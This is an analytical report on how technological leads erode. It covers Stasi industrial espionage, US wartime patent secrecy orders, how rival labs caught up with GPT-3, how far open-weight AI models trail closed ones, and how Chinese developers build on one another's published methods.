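East German sectors that received more stolen information applied for fewer patents afterwards. Patents are only a rough measure of research, but the Stasi estimated that its spying had saved the country about 75 million marks in research spending. In the working paper's simulation, more research at home would have made up for about a quarter of the productivity lost by giving up spying.

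The historian Kristie Macrakis, who has spent over a decade studying the Stasi's databases, argues that the spying ultimately failed. In her view, the secrecy around stolen technology clashed with the openness research needs, and East Germany's own innovation suffered as it put more resources into theft. Early successes included copying IBM's 360 computer, but the programme struggled when the country tried to make advanced memory chips. *Out of Sight* (2008), a study of one of East Germany's most capable spies, also challenges the Stasi's reputation for success.

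This disagreement is partly about what counts as success. Spying can have made industry more productive than it would otherwise have been and still have left it far behind. Meyersson himself, quoted by OODA Loop, called it "a way to keep up", not a way to become a world leader. (The same question arises for AI developers who train their models on a rival's outputs, which is called distillation.)

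### Patents under secrecy orders

Secrecy also has drawbacks for the country that imposes it. In July 1940 Congress allowed the US Patent Office to order inventors to keep their inventions secret if disclosure might harm national defence. Over the next five years the office issued more than 11,000 orders, on roughly one in 25 applications, covering fields including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. An inventor who received one could not get a patent or tell anyone about the invention, and breaking the order could mean two years in prison. In November 1945 the office lifted almost all the orders at once, but kept those on atomic energy.

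Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used that date to measure the effects of the secrecy. He compared secret inventions from early in the war, which stayed hidden for years, with those from 1945, which stayed hidden for a few months. He measured each group against other patents of the same year and type. Simply comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would have been misleading, because the Patent Office had picked the more important inventions to keep secret.

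Among inventors without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. The difference came mostly from patents that other inventors filed three or four years after the original, and it faded in later ones. Secrecy seems to have held back follow-on invention for a few years, but not permanently. The difference did not appear among government contractors, who could ask for permission to share their work with military suppliers.

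Firms that received secrecy orders on a large share of their wartime patent applications were less likely to patent in the same fields afterwards, until at least 1960. Small firms and those without government contracts reacted most. Gross thinks firms probably cut or redirected their research, because if they had kept inventing and just switched from patents to trade secrets, large firms would have reacted more.

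Secrecy also seems to have kept products off the market. Gross searched Du Pont's catalogues for chemical terms that first appeared in wartime patent titles. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared there, but almost none of those from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 the difference had disappeared.

The orders kept the inventions out of public view. Before 1945, new technical words from the titles of secret patents were no more common in published patents and books than other new words, but then they suddenly became more common. Other wartime security rules were also in force, so the orders may not have been the only cause. Word counts from American publications also don't measure what foreign governments knew. Soviet spies were collecting the design of the bomb from Los Alamos during the same years.

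### Delay, and for whom

Historians attribute one to two years of the Soviets' progress to atomic spying, so a Manhattan Project with no leaks might have kept its lead for five or six years instead of four. Nobody has a good estimate of how much the secrecy it did achieve delayed the Soviets, compared with publishing everything. The delay may not have been very long, since the Soviets already had the main design and still needed years to produce the plutonium.

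Assuming Western productivity grew by 2% a year, the published estimate makes two decades of East German spying worth roughly seven years of Western progress. The gap that remained in 1989 was equal to about fifty years of that progress. Secrecy can't explain most of that gap, because the Stasi was receiving over 8,000 items a year and East German industry could make good use of only a few of them.

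Secrecy therefore delayed some more than others. A state with spies and good scientists could get around much of it, while an American firm that obeyed a secrecy order could not sell its own invention or read about anyone else's. A poorer country with neither spies nor reactors would have been far behind with or without secrecy.

The United States also misjudged how long its lead would last. Its analysts knew what they had withheld from publication but not what the Soviets had already taken, and they planned for a Soviet bomb in 1953.

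## How other laboratories matched GPT-3

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model, or program that learns to write by predicting the next piece of text. Leading AI laboratories still explained their methods then, and the paper gave the model's design and training settings. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times more than any earlier language model that used all its parameters at once, according to *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022). It could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples, whereas smaller models needed retraining. OpenAI did not release the weights, so outsiders could use GPT-3 only through the company's online service.

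Ben Cottier studied how other developers caught up with GPT-3 in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which covers nine models and was finished in December 2022. He describes four ways a rival could reach GPT-3's level. In *open publication*, a developer makes a model, code or method public. In *replication*, a developer trains a new model from scratch with the same design and gets within 2% of the original's scores. In *incremental research*, a developer makes a small change to an existing method and produces something as good or better. In *multiple discovery*, two developers reach the same result independently, although both have probably drawn on the same earlier work, as he explains in *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models*. He left out leaks and spying because they did not seem to have played a part so far.

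Other laboratories first matched GPT-3 through incremental research. Those that could afford to copy it usually preferred to build a larger model, or one in another language, that they could present as new. They did not give outsiders wide access to the weights.

### Seven months and 23 months

DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, finished Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI's paper. Gopher had 280 billion parameters, and DeepMind reported in *Scaling Language Models* (2021) that the model had achieved the best results so far on most of 152 tasks.

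Meta, which owns Facebook, was the first to copy GPT-3 itself successfully. It published OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. OPT-175B was also the first model of about GPT-3's standard whose weights outsiders could get, although researchers had to apply for them. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) reported in *OPT* that, without examples, the model roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and did worse on three. Cottier puts it about 2% behind GPT-3 on average, just inside a threshold that he admits is somewhat arbitrary.

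The headline figure of seven months runs to the end of Gopher's training, while the 23 months run to OPT-175B's publication, so the two aren't directly comparable. DeepMind waited a year to publish Gopher, and Cottier guesses that OpenAI had finished GPT-3 in October 2019, seven months before publishing it. The table uses his dates to measure both models' lags in the same way.

| Approximate months | Gopher | OPT-175B |
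|---|---|---|
| From GPT-3's publication to the end of the follower's training | 7 | 20 |
| From GPT-3's publication to the follower's publication | 18 | 23 |
| From the end of GPT-3's training to the end of the follower's | 14 | 27 |

The last row is the time lag in the strict sense.

Meta spent little of its 20 months copying GPT-3. Cottier estimates that the project took 78 days, including 33 days of training. For the rest of the time, Meta had not started, perhaps because it didn't think a copy was worthwhile, the chips were too expensive, or the software wasn't ready. A former Google engineer told Cottier that Google clearly had the resources to build such a model before OpenAI did, but that it might not have been a priority.

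### Why the copy was cheaper

Cottier estimates that the final training run cost OpenAI about $12 million for GPT-3 (possibly anywhere from $5 million to $33 million) and Meta about $1.7 million for OPT-175B. He counts 25 people in the core team for GPT-3 and 11 for OPT-175B. Most of the fall in cost probably came from better chips rather than from OpenAI's paper.

The two companies trained models of the same size on about 300 billion tokens, or pieces of words, so the amount of calculation was similar. OpenAI used NVIDIA's V100 chips. Meta used the newer A100, which cost about the same to rent and could be up to six times as efficient. If Meta got the full sixfold gain, hardware cut the cost by a factor of six, and everything else cut it by a further factor of only about 1.2. The gain from hardware may have been smaller. Training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity and OPT-175B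 took 324, a fourfold fall, according to *BLOOM* (2022). But energy use depends on software as well as chips, so this is only a rough check on the hardware gain.

OpenAI's paper probably helped Meta more by making training easier than by saving money. Zhang and colleagues largely kept to GPT-3's published settings to reduce the risk of unstable training. Cottier estimates that knowing such settings saves about 8% of the computing cost of a copy, or around $440,000. Meta's team still had to restart training by hand at least 35 times in two months because of hardware failures. When the model's errors suddenly grew, the team went back to an earlier saved version and trained it more cautiously. Meta published its logbook of these problems, which passed on some of the team's tacit knowledge.

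In March 2022, DeepMind published a paper that offered a much larger saving, though it came too late for Meta. It showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Cottier calculates that a developer who followed DeepMind's advice could match GPT-3 with about 15 billion parameters and a third of the computation. This saving doesn't depend on the chip, so it shows more clearly how much one published idea can help. But the leaders could use the same advice to improve their own models.

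### What held followers back

Cottier ranks access to computing power as the main obstacle. He estimates that computing power cost 16 times as much as salaries in the average project, with a 90% interval of 3 to 81 times.

Expertise comes next, and it mattered more than salaries suggest because so few people had trained models this large. A team with about $10 million for computing could manage with four people who had two years of relevant experience between them. With only $2 million, it would need talent and equipment that just three to seven laboratories had. Cottier was 85% confident that nobody had publicly produced a comparable model in the two years after the paper without the involvement of a well-funded company that did its own AI research.

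Google and DeepMind already had the computers, data and engineers. Cottier thinks they had not realised how useful a model as large as GPT-3 would be, or how predictably models improve with size. He therefore ranks publicity about what GPT-3 could do as the factor that most sped up followers, ahead of sponsored computing power and open-source tools.

The publicity came mainly from the product. OpenAI had written a deliberately dull paper, and few people searched for GPT-3 online in the first six weeks. Interest exploded in July 2020, when early users of OpenAI's service posted demonstrations such as GPT-3 writing working computer code. Researchers at rival laboratories may have grasped the paper's importance at once, so it's hard to know how much the excitement added. But if demonstrations matter this much, a company that sells access to its model gives away a very useful fact about it, even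 if it publishes no methods. (With the bomb, the demonstration had come first, and the Smyth Report followed within a week.)

Sponsors helped groups that couldn't pay for their own computing. The cloud company CoreWeave provided chips to EleutherAI, a volunteer research group. French public agencies gave the BigScience collaboration about €3 million of supercomputer time, which it used to train BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that anyone could download. This support brought the groups closer to the level the leading laboratories had reached in 2020, but those laboratories had advanced further by then.

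Cottier estimates that running a downloaded copy of BLOOM for a day would cost about $240 and generate 150 million words, while the same amount of text from OpenAI's service would cost $4,000.

### Diffusion cascades

A closed model can become easier to reproduce even if its developer releases nothing more, because other developers publish datasets, software, smaller models and details of their methods. Cottier calls this a *diffusion cascade*.

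OpenAI did not release the software it used to train GPT-3. The chipmaker NVIDIA published its own training software, Megatron-LM, in 2019, and in 2021 it explained how to use it for models larger than GPT-3. EleutherAI built on that software and also released the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text. Meta then used Megatron-LM and part of the Pile to train OPT-175B, and shared the model with other researchers. Like the Cleveland ironmasters who owned shares in the mines, NVIDIA had a financial reason to publish its methods, because it sells more chips when training is easier.

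Cottier guesses that having code for training GPT-3 would have saved EleutherAI two months but Meta only two weeks, because Meta had more engineers who could write it themselves. He thinks the leading laboratories gained very little from code and weights that came out years after GPT-3.

In a cascade, followers learn from each other as well as from the leader, which the simple model leaves out. A leader that keeps its own work secret therefore slows them down less than it might expect. However, the cascade after GPT-3 mostly helped weaker followers reach a level that the leading laboratories had already passed.

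### If OpenAI had not published

Besides the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI published a paper in January 2020 on *scaling laws*, which describe how a model improves with its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. Cottier estimates that without these papers, another developer would have taken about six months to discover the scaling laws or develop a model as capable as GPT-3. His 90% interval is one to 18 months.

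He began by estimating when people should have expected a model like GPT-3. The average trend in training compute pointed to a date 25 months after the real one. The upper end of that trend, which he judged by eye from a chart, pointed to a date two months after. A researcher's offhand comment suggested a year. He gave these estimates weights of 30%, 50% and 20%:

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

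He then cut the estimate to six months, partly because the former Google engineer had found GPT-3 impressive but not surprising, and partly because interest in large language models had been growing since 2018. The result depends heavily on his judgment. With equal weights, the estimate before the cut would have been 13 months.

DeepMind's history suggests a fairly short delay. Its researchers had begun building larger language models before the GPT-3 paper came out, but one of them, Geoffrey Irving, told Cottier that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

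Cottier also uses six months as his estimate of how much GPT-3's release sped up DeepMind and Google. If he is right, DeepMind would otherwise have finished Gopher about 20 months after GPT-3 instead of 14, so publication cut the lag by 30%. His interval implies a cut of between 7% and 56%. But this is the lag in matching one model. OpenAI was still working on better ones, and it could read what DeepMind published about Gopher and Chinchilla.

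### Papers that came late

Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have had the GPT-3 paper ready four months sooner, and that DeepMind could have had the Gopher paper ready nine months sooner. Both companies seem to have waited partly to keep a powerful model from spreading too quickly. An OpenAI employee told the researcher Toby Shevlane that the company had delayed the GPT-3 paper, and that waiting was stressful because a rival might publish first.

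Cottier believes that both delays slowed other developers significantly, but he doesn't estimate by how much. If rivals reacted only when they saw the paper, a four-month delay would have held them back by about four months. The effect would be smaller if they had heard rumours or were about to make the same discovery.

The delay in announcing Gopher also made OpenAI's lead look longer than it was to anyone judging from published work in the summer of 2021. Naver, a South Korean company, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli one, announced models of about GPT-3's size in May and August of that year. DeepMind had finished Gopher before either announcement but didn't disclose it until December.

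### How much the nine cases can show

Cottier acknowledges that he generalises from a few cases in one narrow field, that many of his estimates could be wrong by a large factor, and that several conclusions rest mostly on argument and intuition. He guesses in one place that using GPT-3's published settings saved EleutherAI a month, and in another that it saved two weeks.

His definition of a "GPT-3-like" model also leaves out at least one important follower, Google's GLaM, because it uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* reports that GLaM, which appeared 18 months after GPT-3, was more accurate and took 2.8 times less energy to train.

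The data also don't distinguish groups that couldn't copy GPT-3 from groups that could have but did something else. *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022) recounts that the group EleutherAI began in July 2020 with the goal of making a public copy of GPT-3. But its largest language model had only 20 billion parameters. Cottier attributes this to a shortage of chips. The model's main developer told him there was a 40–50% chance that the team had the necessary skills. Phang and colleagues don't explain why the group stopped at 20 billion, so it may also have changed its priorities.

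If capable groups chose not to copy GPT-3, the 23-month figure overstates how long it takes to copy a published model. The 78 days the project took are probably a better estimate for a company with Meta's money and staff, using the chips and software of 2022.

### Leading laboratories publish less

In 2022 Cottier estimated a 70% chance that the three leading developers of language models, then Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, would publish less than they had in the previous three years. He expected them to protect their lead and products, avoid attention from regulators and worry about misuse. At the time, the developers of all nine models in his study had published details of the models' design, training and settings.

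His prediction has largely come true. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) reports that outsiders now know very little about how the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude design and train them, and attributes the growing secrecy partly to competition. Even Meta, which had published its logbook for OPT-175B, released no technical report for Llama 4, and Google published its Gemini 2.5 report significantly late, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes.

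Attempts to measure the change are less conclusive. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on how much they disclose, the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. However, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* explains that the index had also become stricter and some companies had stopped submitting reports, so the fall probably overstates the change in companies' behaviour.

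Companies' share of conference papers began to fall before Cottier made his prediction. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that the share with industry funding declined after 2020, although companies may have been publishing elsewhere. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) finds that the share of papers with an industry author at five AI conferences peaked between 2018 and 2021 and was lower by 2024. Recent industry papers are better documented, possibly because companies now mainly publish work that no longer gives them an advantage. These figures cover the whole industry, so they are weaker evidence about the few companies at the frontier.

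Cottier also gave a 70% chance that at least one developer would stay within a year of the frontier over the following five years and deliberately spread what it had built. That prediction has held so far, with the best downloadable models only months behind in late 2026.

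## How far downloadable AI models trail the best closed ones

People can use the most capable AI models only through their developers' services, but anyone can download an open-weight model and run it. Most of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies. Estimates of how far they trail the best closed models range from about two months to ten, because researchers use different tests and count the months differently.

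### A worked example

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. It scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, which the AI testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) compiles from a set of difficult tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the time lag from the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high. For GLM-5.2, that was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released on 5 March, so the lag is 103 days, or 3.4 months. By June the best closed model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which scored 60, 9 points more than GLM-5.2. Fable 5 had come out only a week before GLM-5.2, and it widened the gap in scores without changing the time lag.

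This is a *backward-looking* gap, because it measures how long ago closed models reached the level of today's open-weight models. A *forward-looking* gap is the time until an open-weight model matches today's best closed one. Planners usually need the forward-looking gap, but nobody can measure it until an open-weight model has caught up.

Open-weight models took at most 148 days to catch up with Fable 5. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and the model scored higher than Fable 5 on a newer index used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The backward-looking gap in June was 3.4 months, but the forward-looking gap turned out to be at most 4.9 months.

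The lag also depends on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same date. Lags measured on release day are low points. If a new open-weight model comes out every three months, each two months behind, the lag ranges from two months to five and averages three and a half.

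### Epoch AI's index

Models released years apart are hard to compare with one set of tests, because tests that challenged the models of 2023 are too easy for those of 2026. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research institute Epoch AI, therefore combines many old and new tests into a single scale. OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) scores about 126 on it, and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) scores about 158.

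In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch measured how much later open-weight models reached each score that both kinds of model had reached. The average gap in scores was 7 points.

The lag has varied widely around that average. Open-weight models took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but in the summer of 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

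Epoch AI repeated the exercise for 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found an average lag of four months and a level gap of 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This time, for each day in the period, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last time the best closed model had not been significantly better.

To decide what counts as significantly better, Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results. If the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations, Epoch treated it as having caught up. This rule is generous because a model can pass it while probably being worse. For example, Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, but the rule may treat it as having caught up with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released the previous November and scored 153.5. When Epoch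 required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open-weight models are falling behind. Four months is within the first estimate's margin of error, and the first estimate gave equal weight to each level of capability, while the second gave equal weight to each day. In the first, the long wait for GPT-4 therefore counted for only the few points it covered. The first also left out levels that open-weight models had not reached, which probably made the lag look shorter.

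### Public and private tests

Epoch warns that its estimate probably understates the gap, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions are secret. A developer can train a model on problems that resemble a public test, and the test questions can also end up in the training data by accident.

A 2026 comparison used 17 tests, eight of them private, to estimate how far open-weight models trail closed ones. It made about 110 measurements of the time between a closed model first passing a given score on a test, such as 40%, and an open-weight model doing the same. Open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. On both kinds of test, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and it has grown since.

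This method tends to produce longer lags than Epoch's. If a new model raises the open-weight record from 20% to 40%, the method can count the lags at 25%, 30% and 35% as well as at 40%, and closed models may have passed the lower scores much earlier. The 8 to 10 months therefore can't be compared directly with Epoch's four. But the same method was used for both kinds of test, so it doesn't explain why the lag was about four months longer on the private ones.

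Other features of the data may exaggerate that difference. OpenAI had access to some of the problems in one of the private mathematics tests. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse than the originals. Few of the tests covered every important model, so someone had to judge which waiting times to trust. An AI model made most of those judgments, and the people in charge overruled some.

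The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, avoided the hosting problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and checked that it could reproduce the developer's scores on two tests. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. That is a lag of about six months, compared with 3.4 months on the Intelligence Index.

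CAISI used a method from the study of school exams, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question together:

**chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))**

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. CAISI scales the scores so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves half the tasks at a given difficulty, a model 400 points better should solve about 91% of them.

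Results on individual tests show how much the choice of test matters. Claude Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Questions | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | Public | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Public | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Fixing faults in software (SWE-Bench Verified) | Public | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
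| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | Private | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

The mathematics test is now too easy to distinguish these models. PortBench separates them clearly, but it is a single test, and it is both harder and private, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from the test being private. The PortBench result does cast doubt on Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2 falls between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, because CAISI found it significantly worse on that test than the older Opus 4.6.

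Artificial Analysis got a similar result when it changed its index in October 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the old version. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that this was 2 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and only 3 behind Claude Opus 5.5. On the new version, which gave 60% of the weight to tests with private questions or answers, Kimi scored 46, which was 12 points behind Opus 5.5 and 11 behind GPT-6 Astra.

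Artificial Analysis had already started adding private tests in September "to prevent gaming". But the October change also brought in harder tests and different subjects, so gaming may explain only part of the wider gap. Kimi solved 34% of a new set of scientific research tasks, while GPT-6 Astra solved 63%. Kimi beat every other model on one of the coding tests that stayed in the index.

### Different lags for the same model

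Estimates of the lag can differ by a factor of two or more, even for a single model. The table's 3.5-month figure is a new calculation from Epoch's October 2025 scores.

| Open-weight model | Shorter estimate | Longer estimate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) | 3.5 months, from Epoch AI's scores | 9.8 months (yaroslavvb) |
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 4.3 months (Raschka) | 8.5 months, for an update released in May (Cloutier and colleagues) |
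| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 3.4 months (yaroslavvb) | about 6 months (CAISI) |

The largest disagreement is about DeepSeek V3. By yaroslavvb's calculation, it only matched Claude 3 Opus, which was then almost ten months old. Epoch's scale puts it well ahead of that model, by 132 points to 127. The version of the Intelligence Index that yaroslavvb used is made up of tests chosen to challenge the models of 2026. Models from 2023 score so low on it that their order is unreliable, as yaroslavvb acknowledges, and the same may be true of some from 2024. In yaroslavvb's figures, the lag falls from nearly 10 months for DeepSeek V3 to between 2 and 3.5 months more recently, but much of that fall disappears if V3 was really three or four months behind.

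Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, avoid the problem by dividing the history into three eras and using different tests for each. They measure a forward-looking gap, the time open-weight models took to match the first important closed model of the era. The gap was 8.5 months in the second era, which began when OpenAI released its first model trained to reason at length before answering. In the third, the era of models that carry out long tasks on a computer, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

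That conclusion depends on which model starts the third era. They chose Opus 4.5 because users found it more reliable, although GPT-5.2 scored higher on their own tests. Open-weight models took six months to match GPT-5.2, and a fall from 8.5 months to six is much less than a halving. It is also hard to identify a trend from only three eras.

Their account of a cycle seems more reliable. A closed laboratory makes an advance and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and close the gap. The gap will therefore look much larger just after a jump than just before the next one, which may be why it looked so small in the summer of 2024 and again in early 2025.

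A steadily shrinking gap would eventually reach zero. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* predicted that this would happen on the date in its title. Raschka published his figure of 93 days on that date.

### Models that laboratories keep to themselves

All these estimates compare models that the public or outside testers can use. But laboratories hold some models back for months, as DeepMind did with Gopher, and never release others. In the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates and reported that both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released. An Anthropic mathematician had already used one unreleased model to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than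 150 years.

To get the lag between the laboratories themselves, the measured lag needs a correction:

**lag between laboratories = measured lag + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release**

Cloutier and colleagues estimate that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, and suggest that Anthropic may have finished training Mythos 114 days (3.7 months) before it released Fable 5. If the leader waits 3.7 months after training and the follower waits one month, a measured lag of 3.4 months between releases becomes a lag of 3.4 + 3.7 − 1 = 6.1 months between the ends of training. The follower's one month is an invented figure, but followers do wait too. Moonshot, for example, offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service 12 days before it released the weights.

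If the leading companies always held models back for the same length of time, the measured lag would be too short but its trend would be unaffected. The trend becomes misleading if they start to hold models back for longer. Mills reports that people at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did that, open-weight models would eventually pass the last closed model on public sale, and the measured lag would fall to zero even if the companies' real lead was growing.

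This is an error if the question is which laboratory is ahead, because the answer also depends on models that nobody outside the laboratories can test. Comparing releases is the right way to estimate how soon the public will be able to download what it can now only rent.

### Abilities the tests miss

Cloutier and colleagues say that Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, may score higher than Fable 5 on their tests, yet they still prefer Fable 5 for daily work. Part of the reason is the software Anthropic has built around its models, but they also think tests are an imperfect guide to real work.

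Narrower tests often show a longer lag than the general indexes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, and six to seven months in cybersecurity. The furniture test may be a better guide to how models handle unfamiliar work, because developers have less reason to train for it than for a famous coding test. But it covers only 60 photographs and one kind of task.

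Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could train their models directly on feedback from users. This may also give them an advantage that few tests measure. Developers of downloadable models see less user feedback, because people can run the models without sending anything back. Interconnects describes open-weight models as in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

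### The range and the trend

In late 2026 the best open-weight models were probably three to nine months behind the best closed models on public sale. The low end comes from general indexes such as Raschka's. The high end is slightly below the lag found in private tests, because the 17-test comparison tends to produce long lags. Six months is a reasonable single figure, since CAISI's assessment and Epoch's stricter rule both support it. The lag seems to fall to about two months only on the day a strong open-weight model comes out. A lag of ten months or more is plausible if the closed laboratories' unreleased models are included, but outsiders can't measure it.

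The lag has probably fallen since 2023, when open-weight developers were partway through the 14 months they took to match GPT-4. It has shown no clear trend since mid-2024. Epoch's estimates and the 17-test comparison suggest that the lag has grown, while yaroslavvb and Cloutier et al. find that it has shrunk. The differences between methods are larger than any of these changes.

Each month of lag now covers more progress than it used to. On Epoch's scale, the best closed model improved by about 4 points in the 15 months to June 2024, and by about 6 points in the five months to April 2026. The gap in capability can therefore widen even when the lag in months stays the same, as happens in the simple model when the leader's pace and the follower's own research rise together.

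The leading closed laboratories also became much more secretive about their methods over these years. If that slowed open-weight developers, the effect was either too small to show up in these measurements or offset by something else.

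## Why Chinese open-weight developers stay close to the frontier

The best Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the leading American models, even though Chinese developers have far less computing power. The leading American laboratories now publish little about their methods, so their openness can't explain much of this. Chinese developers do publish their methods and build on one another's. American companies say that Chinese developers also train on the answers of closed models, which would be a leak rather than a form of sharing.

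### What DeepSeek published

DeepSeek published technical reports for its V3 model, released in December 2024, and for R1, a reasoning model built on V3 and released a month later. *DeepSeek* (2025), a survey of the company's work, highlights four methods. Latent attention saves memory by compressing the record of earlier text that a language model refers back to. DeepSeek's version of mixture of experts splits the model into many small parts and uses only a few of them for each token. Multi-token prediction trains the model to predict more than one token ahead. GRPO has the model answer the same question several times and reinforces the answers that beat the average.

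Moonshot based its Kimi K2 model on DeepSeek's design. Its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes the architecture as "similar to DeepSeek-V3". According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), Moonshot raised the number of experts from 256 to 384 because its tests showed that more experts reduced errors for the same amount of computation.

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, took even more from DeepSeek. *GLM-5* (2026), its report, credits DeepSeek with sparse attention, a newer method in which a small component called an indexer picks out the earlier tokens that matter and the model skips the rest. Z.ai says this cuts attention computation for long texts by a factor of 1.5 to 2. GLM-5 also uses latent attention and multi-token prediction.

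Z.ai couldn't simply copy these methods. Latent attention stored 576 numbers instead of the 2,048 stored by the method it replaced, but it didn't work well with the way Z.ai trained its models, and the score on one coding test fell from 38.5% to 33.5%. Z.ai then adjusted its training method, which raised the score to 36.7%. It also changed multi-token prediction, and on Z.ai's own test prompts GLM-5 got 2.76 usable tokens from each round of guessing, compared with 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2. This is an example of absorptive capacity, since a developer without Z.ai's experience might have concluded that latent attention didn't work.

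Z.ai converted its model to DeepSeek's sparse attention with about 20 billion tokens of training, whereas DeepSeek had used 944 billion for its own model.

The borrowing has continued. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) notes that Z.ai made four layers of GLM-5.2 share one indexer. According to *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026 by replacing latent attention with a version of DeepSeek's sparse attention in 24 of Kimi K3's 93 layers. The other 69 layers use a method that Moonshot developed and published itself. It is harder to tell how much DeepSeek has gained in return. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) cites Z.ai's GLM-4.5 report, but the citation alone doesn't show that DeepSeek used anything from that report.

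This closely resembles collective invention in Cornwall. Bessen and Nuvolari's explanation is that firms lose little by sharing while a shortage keeps them from taking each other's customers. That may apply here too, because Chinese AI companies are short of chips. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after launching Kimi K3 because it lacked computing power, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. If this explanation is right, the sharing could fade once chips are plentiful. Moonshot already shares its tools more freely than its product. It released six sets of engineering software under permissive licences but the model's weights under a more restrictive one, according to *Kimi K3*, a set of research notes.

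### Why sharing may not close the gap

American laboratories can read the same reports, and a method that helps both sides equally leaves a tenfold difference in computing power unchanged, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out. Epoch AI concludes that the leaders probably innovate at least as fast as the followers, even though a shortage of chips forces the followers to be economical and their smaller training runs make risky ideas less expensive to try. The leaders can run many more experiments, and they pay better. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

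It also gives reasons to doubt that copying saves followers much. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai still use far more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, so reading other developers' reports has clearly not spared them from having to find out what works. Sharing has probably helped Chinese developers keep up with each other more than it has helped them gain on American developers.

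### Training on American models' answers

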